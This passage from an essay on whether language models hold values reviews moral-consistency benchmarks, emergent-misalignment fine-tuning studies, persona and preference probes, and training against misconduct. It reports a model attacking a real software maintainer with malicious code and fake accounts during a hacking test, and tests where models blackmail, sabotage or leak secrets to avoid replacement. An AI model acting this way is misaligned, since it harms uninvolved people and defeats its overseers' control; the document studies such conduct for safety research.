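People are also inconsistent. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which human moral judgements shifted with the order and wording of the scenarios, and they regard it as unsettled whether language models are worse. Neither they nor Libert and colleagues put their questions to people. However, the earlier study, which used the same kind of situations, found that human moral judgements were transitive under suitable models of random choice.

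The comparison is also unfair to the language models in one respect, because Wasson and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning. They did this because they needed the probabilities of the first thing each model would write. Models that reason first sometimes reach different conclusions, and nobody yet knows whether their choices would be more orderly.

### A kinder test

The wording of a test can also lead it to understate what a model knows. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with a checklist, written by professional philosophers, of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' analyses met only about 60% to 75% of the items. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) suspected that the task was partly to blame, because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays, and a good essay does not mention everything.

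So they asked the models to write checklists as well. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for their essays. The gain was larger for small models. For example, coverage rose from 54% to 86% for Llama 3.1 8B.

The philosophers' checklists also had faults. *MoReBench*'s instructions require each item to describe something that most good answers would contain, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the items were too specific. Some combined two requirements or required a point to be made in a particular way. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 propose changes to the items and Gemini 3.1 Pro review them. With the rewritten items, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and each model gained between 17 and 21 points.

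These results make it hard to maintain that language models overlook most of what matters in a dilemma. The original low scores are also hard to interpret because no philosopher wrote an essay for comparison, so we don't know whether a philosopher would score above 70%. It is less clear whether the results show that models weigh those considerations well. More general items are easier to satisfy, so some of the rise in scores was inevitable. Small models also wrote checklists nearly as well as large ones, which suggests that listing considerations is easier than weighing them.

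Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a model can mention a consideration without using it. A model that lists "the resident's safety" and then recommends silence for reasons unconnected with safety still earns the mark for listing it. Zhu and Lazar accept that checklists cannot establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations listed before it, or whether a model makes its judgements for the right sort of reasons.

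Written dilemmas also make the task much easier for a model. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most tests use ready-made scenarios whose morally important features already stand out, and seldom check whether a model notices that it needs more information. The writer of such a scenario has already picked out what matters, as the nurse did for the care-home rule. A real assistant has to do this itself, for example by noticing one worrying remark in an afternoon of talk about the weather.

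### Calling it harmful and doing it anyway

In the examples so far, the models mostly answered questions or made one choice in a short script. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it treated the maintainer as a simulated character.

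Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the episode in a simulation with no internet access. They took a summary of the model's work up to the point where it was about to submit the code, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person, unconnected with the test. They then either let the model carry on with its task or asked it directly about what it was doing.

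From about four clarifications onward, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules of the test. But it kept attacking or preparing to attack, including in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in three models. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. These results come from hacking exercises with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off, so they may not hold for a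 care-home assistant.

A carer can also say that something is wrong and then do it. We usually explain this by saying that she cares about the harm but wanted something else more, and we expect signs of conflict, such as hesitation or an excuse. Mythos 5 did produce excuses. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although a human programmer using such an assistant would have one too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning".

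In a person, motivated reasoning would suggest some concern for the victim, since someone who didn't care would need no excuse. That inference is weaker here. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, in which case the excuses may be a learned habit. Many attacks also came with no excuse, as only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

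Sixteen clarifications that the attacks would affect a real person stopped none of them, while one further section forbidding them stopped 22 out of 25. Here, Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to a prohibition than to the facts that made the attack wrong. On the functionalist account, concern for other people would be a single state that affects both what someone says about harm and what they do about it. But whatever produced the model's answers about harm had little influence on its conduct.

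A model could rank wrongs consistently, however the questions are worded or ordered, and the ranking might still affect nothing except its answers to such questions. Any test that consists only of questions has this problem.

### If a model passed

A system could always choose whichever situation takes more letters to describe. If no two descriptions had the same length, its choices would be perfectly transitive and certain, and swapping the two situations would not change them. It would therefore meet all three of Wasson and colleagues' standards in every set. They say that transitivity is "necessary – but not sufficient" for the kind of competence they have in mind, because a process with no moral content could also produce it. Libert and colleagues likewise treat their four conditions only as requirements for a coherent policy. Their rewordings would expose the system that counts letters,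 but not the complete table or the carer who behaves well because she fears her dead mother.

Even a genuine ranking of wrongs would be only part of a value system. Kierans and colleagues observe that people who care about harm may still disagree about what to do. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a follower of Kant will not use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent. A ranking with harm at the top doesn't show whether the model is more like the utilitarian or the Kantian.

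It is also debatable whether a value system needs a ranking. Someone who agrees with Dancy that a feature's importance depends on its context might think disloyalty is worse when compared with a small unfairness than when compared with an injury. She could weigh every pair carefully and still make circular choices. This does not justify a judgement that changes when the same two situations are presented in the opposite order, because the order is morally irrelevant. Judgements that change with order or wording alone are therefore better evidence against a model having a value system than circular choices are.

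Failing these tests does not show that a model has no values, since people's values have gaps too. The three models that refused to trade on inside information at every temperature may have had something like a settled commitment against doing so, regardless of what they would have done about the leak.

A pass would mean more for a real model than for the imaginary table. If testers used unpublished dilemmas, varied the wording, and watched what the model did as well as what it wrote, no stored list could account for consistent success. The model would have to be working something out from the morally relevant details, which might be either how to keep people from harm or what a good adviser would say and do in front of a tester.

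## Are language models look-up tables? Evidence from inside

A language model stores billions of numbers, called *weights*, and puts every input through the same series of calculations to work out what is likely to come next. It is therefore not literally a look-up table, which would store inputs with their outputs. Shieber's argument from physics also rules out a complete table of conversations. But people who call language models look-up tables usually mean something looser, such as that a model can do only what is close to something in its training data. That could be true even of a system that calculates, and it would matter for values, because such a model might behave well only where somebody had shown it how.

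### The look-up theory

In *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), Tom Cunningham proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains tasks that are similar enough. Models have seen far more examples than any person, but they generalize from them less well. So the rarity of a task should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", chess with slightly altered rules. He expects a typical person to play it only somewhat worse than chess, and a typical model to play it far worse. He allows that a model can do a rare task if it divides into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia.

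A system like this is less like a table than like the care-home assistant that copied its answer from the most similar stored case. The theory then depends on what counts as similar enough. Language models have now solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and no training data contained the solutions. The theory could still be right if every proof is made of familiar steps, and perhaps it is, as most human proofs are. But the experts knew those steps too and hadn't found which ones to use, or in what order. If finding that counts as looking something up, we can no longer infer much from the theory about what a model cannot do.

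A subtler version of the view allows for calculation. It holds that a model contains an enormous number of short procedures, each suited to one kind of problem, and quickly picks one that seems to fit. We would then expect a model that is stuck to try one strategy after another without learning much from each failure, and to misbehave opportunistically instead of following a long plan. Safety training would mean finding the bad procedures and weakening them one by one. However, people also rely on shortcuts most of the time. And when a model writes out its reasoning, it can chain many short procedures together, which may let it do things that no single procedure could.

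Some models behave much like simple statistical rules. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) compares models with rules based on how often words follow one another in the training text. For a model trained on simple children's stories, one of the rules picked the same next word as the model up to 79% of the time. The paper offers this only as a description, because nobody can tell which rule will match until the model has made its prediction.

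Looking inside a network is more informative. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 2 = 1. There are 12,769 possible sums. The network soon learned the sums in its training set but failed on the rest, as a partial table would. Much later in training it began to get nearly all the others right, and the researchers found that it was now computing each addition as a rotation around a circle. Its answers to the training sums were correct both before and after this change, so the change could not be detected from those answers. A large language model may well use both methods, with some behaviour memorised and some computed.

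### One lesson, many changes

If a language model stored its behaviour in separate rows, as a look-up table does, training it on one narrow subject would change its behaviour only on that subject.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations that have nothing to do with code. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and *fine-tuned* it, which means training it a little further on a small set of examples. Their 6,000 examples were requests for code, answered with code that contained security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour *emergent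 misalignment*.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. In their most important control, Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause it. The model seems to have responded to what the code suggested about the sort of assistant that would write it.

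Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each area, they trained some copies of the model on wrong answers and others on correct ones, and only the wrong answers led to broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on bad advice about cars first suggested robbing a bank.

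A very small change to a network can cause emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in models with only half a billion weights, and also after adding a single rank-1 adapter, a component that can shift the network's activity along only one line. The misalignment also seemed easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned copy on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%.

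Some of these findings may be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a very quick recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad conduct. In Nadaf's experiments on a smaller model, the security-course control didn't lower the rate of misaligned answers. Copies trained on the flawed code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for copies trained on the same code presented as teaching material.

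Domingues and colleagues therefore tested the effect more systematically, on eight models and thirteen sets of bad examples. They used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, and excluded items from the area in which a model had received its bad training. Their score is the amount a model worsened divided by the most it could have worsened. A model that misbehaves 20% of the time before training and 60% afterwards has worsened by 40 points out of a possible 80, so it scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. Copies trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero.

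The misconduct also took different forms. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates of misconduct on Betley's eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, the two models' scores for at least one kind of misconduct differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning would not produce such differences if it only moved models along a single scale from good to evil. If the models were tables of independent rows, we would not expect the misconduct to spread at all.

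Training a model on one good value can also change how it acts on other values in unexpected ways. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained separate copies of four models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, and measured how each copy's conduct changed on the other values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes (correlation 0.05). The similarity between a model's internal activity on examples of the two values predicted them much better (0.45). An engineer who trains a model on "discretion" therefore cannot work out from the word's meaning what else the model will learn.

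### A switch between characters

A defender of the look-up view could explain much of this with a switch between tables. Suppose an assistant had two tables, one written by a kind nurse and one by a cruel nurse, and a setting that determined which one it used. A short lesson that flipped the setting would make the assistant cruel about everything at once without changing a row in either table.

Wang and colleagues favour roughly this explanation, but with characters in place of tables. A language model learns from text by and about all sorts of people, including villains. Training it on bad advice strengthens a character who would give bad advice, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. To look for such characters, they examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it calculates while processing a text. They used a tool that separates these into 2.1 million features.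 One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious people, so they called it the "toxic persona". It was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better.

Measuring this feature sometimes revealed a problem that the model's answers did not. When only 5% of a model's training examples were bad, the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions, but the toxic persona feature was already more active.

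The character seems to exist in the model before the bad training starts. Nadaf had an ordinary model process the same text after a description of the speaker as reckless and again after a description of the speaker as careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Blocking this difference during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same kind left them at 27.5%. Adding the difference to the original model, without any bad training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) similarly found that a model's activations on a question before the bad training helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

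In Nadaf's experiment, the blocked model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The block may therefore have kept the model from learning to give bad advice, rather than from generalizing what it learned.

Researchers have found similar patterns for particular traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes patterns for evil, flattery and making things up. Adding any of them to the model's activations changes its character. Traits also affect one another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports on a model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Adding a pattern for honesty, taken from the model before that training, reduced the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

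These results count against the look-up view in one important way, because these models contain something an engineer could adjust to make them more honest everywhere, and the complete table does not. But a switch between characters is not itself a value. The assistant with two tables has a switch that affects every answer, yet neither table weighs one consideration against another.

### Reading a preference and changing it

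In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something closer to values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The larger models' choices were more orderly, and for the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. But they presented each pair in both orders and averaged each model's answers, and Wasson and colleagues showed that averaging can create a ranking that isn't present in any single set of choices.

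Mazeika and colleagues also trained a *linear probe* to predict how highly a model ranked an outcome from the model's internal activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

A successful probe shows that someone can read the information out of the network, but the network may not use it. For example, an engineer could write a formula that estimates a resident's danger from the complete table's record of past inputs, and the formula might be very accurate. The table itself never calculates the danger, though, and it contains no danger score that she could raise to see what happens.

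Researchers can change a language model's internal activations and see whether its choices change. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict its preferences from its activations. The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the model's preferences at 0.87. The probe also gave them a "preference vector", a pattern of activations that goes with favouring a task. They added this pattern to the activations for the words describing one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random pattern of the same strength made no difference.

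So the model seems to have an internal state that represents how good an option is and helps determine what the model chooses. Neither the partial nor the complete table has such a state. However, the best layer for reading this state was the network's 32nd, where the probe's predictions carried over best to new cases, while changing the activations had the most effect at the 23rd.

Adding a pattern to a model shows what the pattern can cause, but not that the model normally depends on it. Removing the pattern is a better test of that. Adding Nadaf's pattern could produce a great deal of misalignment, but blocking it in a model that was already misaligned removed only about a third of the misalignment.

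Gilg and colleagues also told the model to play an evil character. The preference vector scored harmless tasks above harmful ones for the ordinary assistant, but the order reversed for the evil character. Scores from a comparison probe that used only an encoding of the text did not reverse, so the vector was probably tracking more than the subject matter. The vector also changed the choices of every other character they tried. It therefore seems to represent whatever the current character favours, whether that character is kind or cruel. They found no clear sign that the model also had preferences of its own that stayed the same across characters.

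This complicates Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion, because the value system they measured may belong to the character and not to the model. That might be good enough for a care home, since the residents only interact with the assistant character. But the manager would want to know how easily a message typed by a resident's nephew could make the model play a different character.

Training on choices partly changes these internal evaluations. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes an internal measure of value linked to a model's preferences and confidence. Researchers trained 50 models to always pick a particular word from a short list. The measure was highest for that word in 21% of trials before training and 36% after, so in most trials it was still highest for a different word.

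All these patterns are spread across many neurons. Some interpretability researchers now argue that single neurons often have one main function. If so, networks would be easier to interpret, but we would learn little about values from that alone. A neuron that responded only to mentions of falls would do part of what the nurse did for the care-home rule, but whether the model cares about falls depends on what that neuron's activity affects.

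### Examples and reasons

The four original care-home verdicts fitted at least three different rules. Examples of good conduct also fit more than one rule, and telling a model the reasons for that conduct might determine which rule it learns.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this by training two copies of a small model on documents about how the model should behave. One set of documents explained the model's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a concern for affordability. The other explained the same preferences by a fondness for America. Both copies then trained on the same conversations, which expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper things in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions in politics. Because the conversations were the same, the difference came from the reasons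 given in the documents.

Li and colleagues also tried the method on serious misconduct. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking secrets. The training examples were short conversations, quite unlike the test. Training on both documents and examples reduced Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misconduct from 68% of runs to 5%, while training only on examples that included written reasoning reduced it to 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with both and to 14% with the examples alone, but the two approaches did equally well when they used many more examples.

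*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The test put Claude Sonnet 4 in situations where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Amount | Rate of misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
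| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Thoughtful advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most impressive because in the training examples, the model only advises people who face dilemmas, yet the training changed what the model did when it faced a dilemma itself. Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Claude model that Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But like a partial look-up table, it was weaker in situations far from its training, where it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

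Kutasov and colleagues conclude that examples of good behaviour are often not enough and that a model has to learn why the behaviour is good. The evidence is strong, but the answers with reasons were also better in other ways, so the reasons may not explain the whole effect. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and without that step the rate was 19%. More detailed rules can also help. Li and colleagues started from five bare rules and added either explanations or more rules to the documents, and both reduced misconduct. The explanations did more to stop models from twisting their rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such twisting fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

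In Hills's terms, these models can do more than a carer who follows a manual, because they draw similar conclusions from similar reasons in cases they were never shown. But they may have learned what kind of character they are supposed to be without learning to care about what that character cares about. Kutasov and colleagues found that fictional stories about admirable AIs, combined with documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models also gave different answers when asked about Claude's beliefs than when asked about their own.

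These experiments measured what the models did, so they do not show whether a model acts for the reasons it gives. Mythos 5 could recognise that its attack would harm a real person and still carry on with it. An inspector could investigate this by combining the two kinds of experiment. She would look for the state inside the assistant that represents the danger to a resident, change only that state, and see whether the assistant's explanation, decision and later conduct all changed as well.
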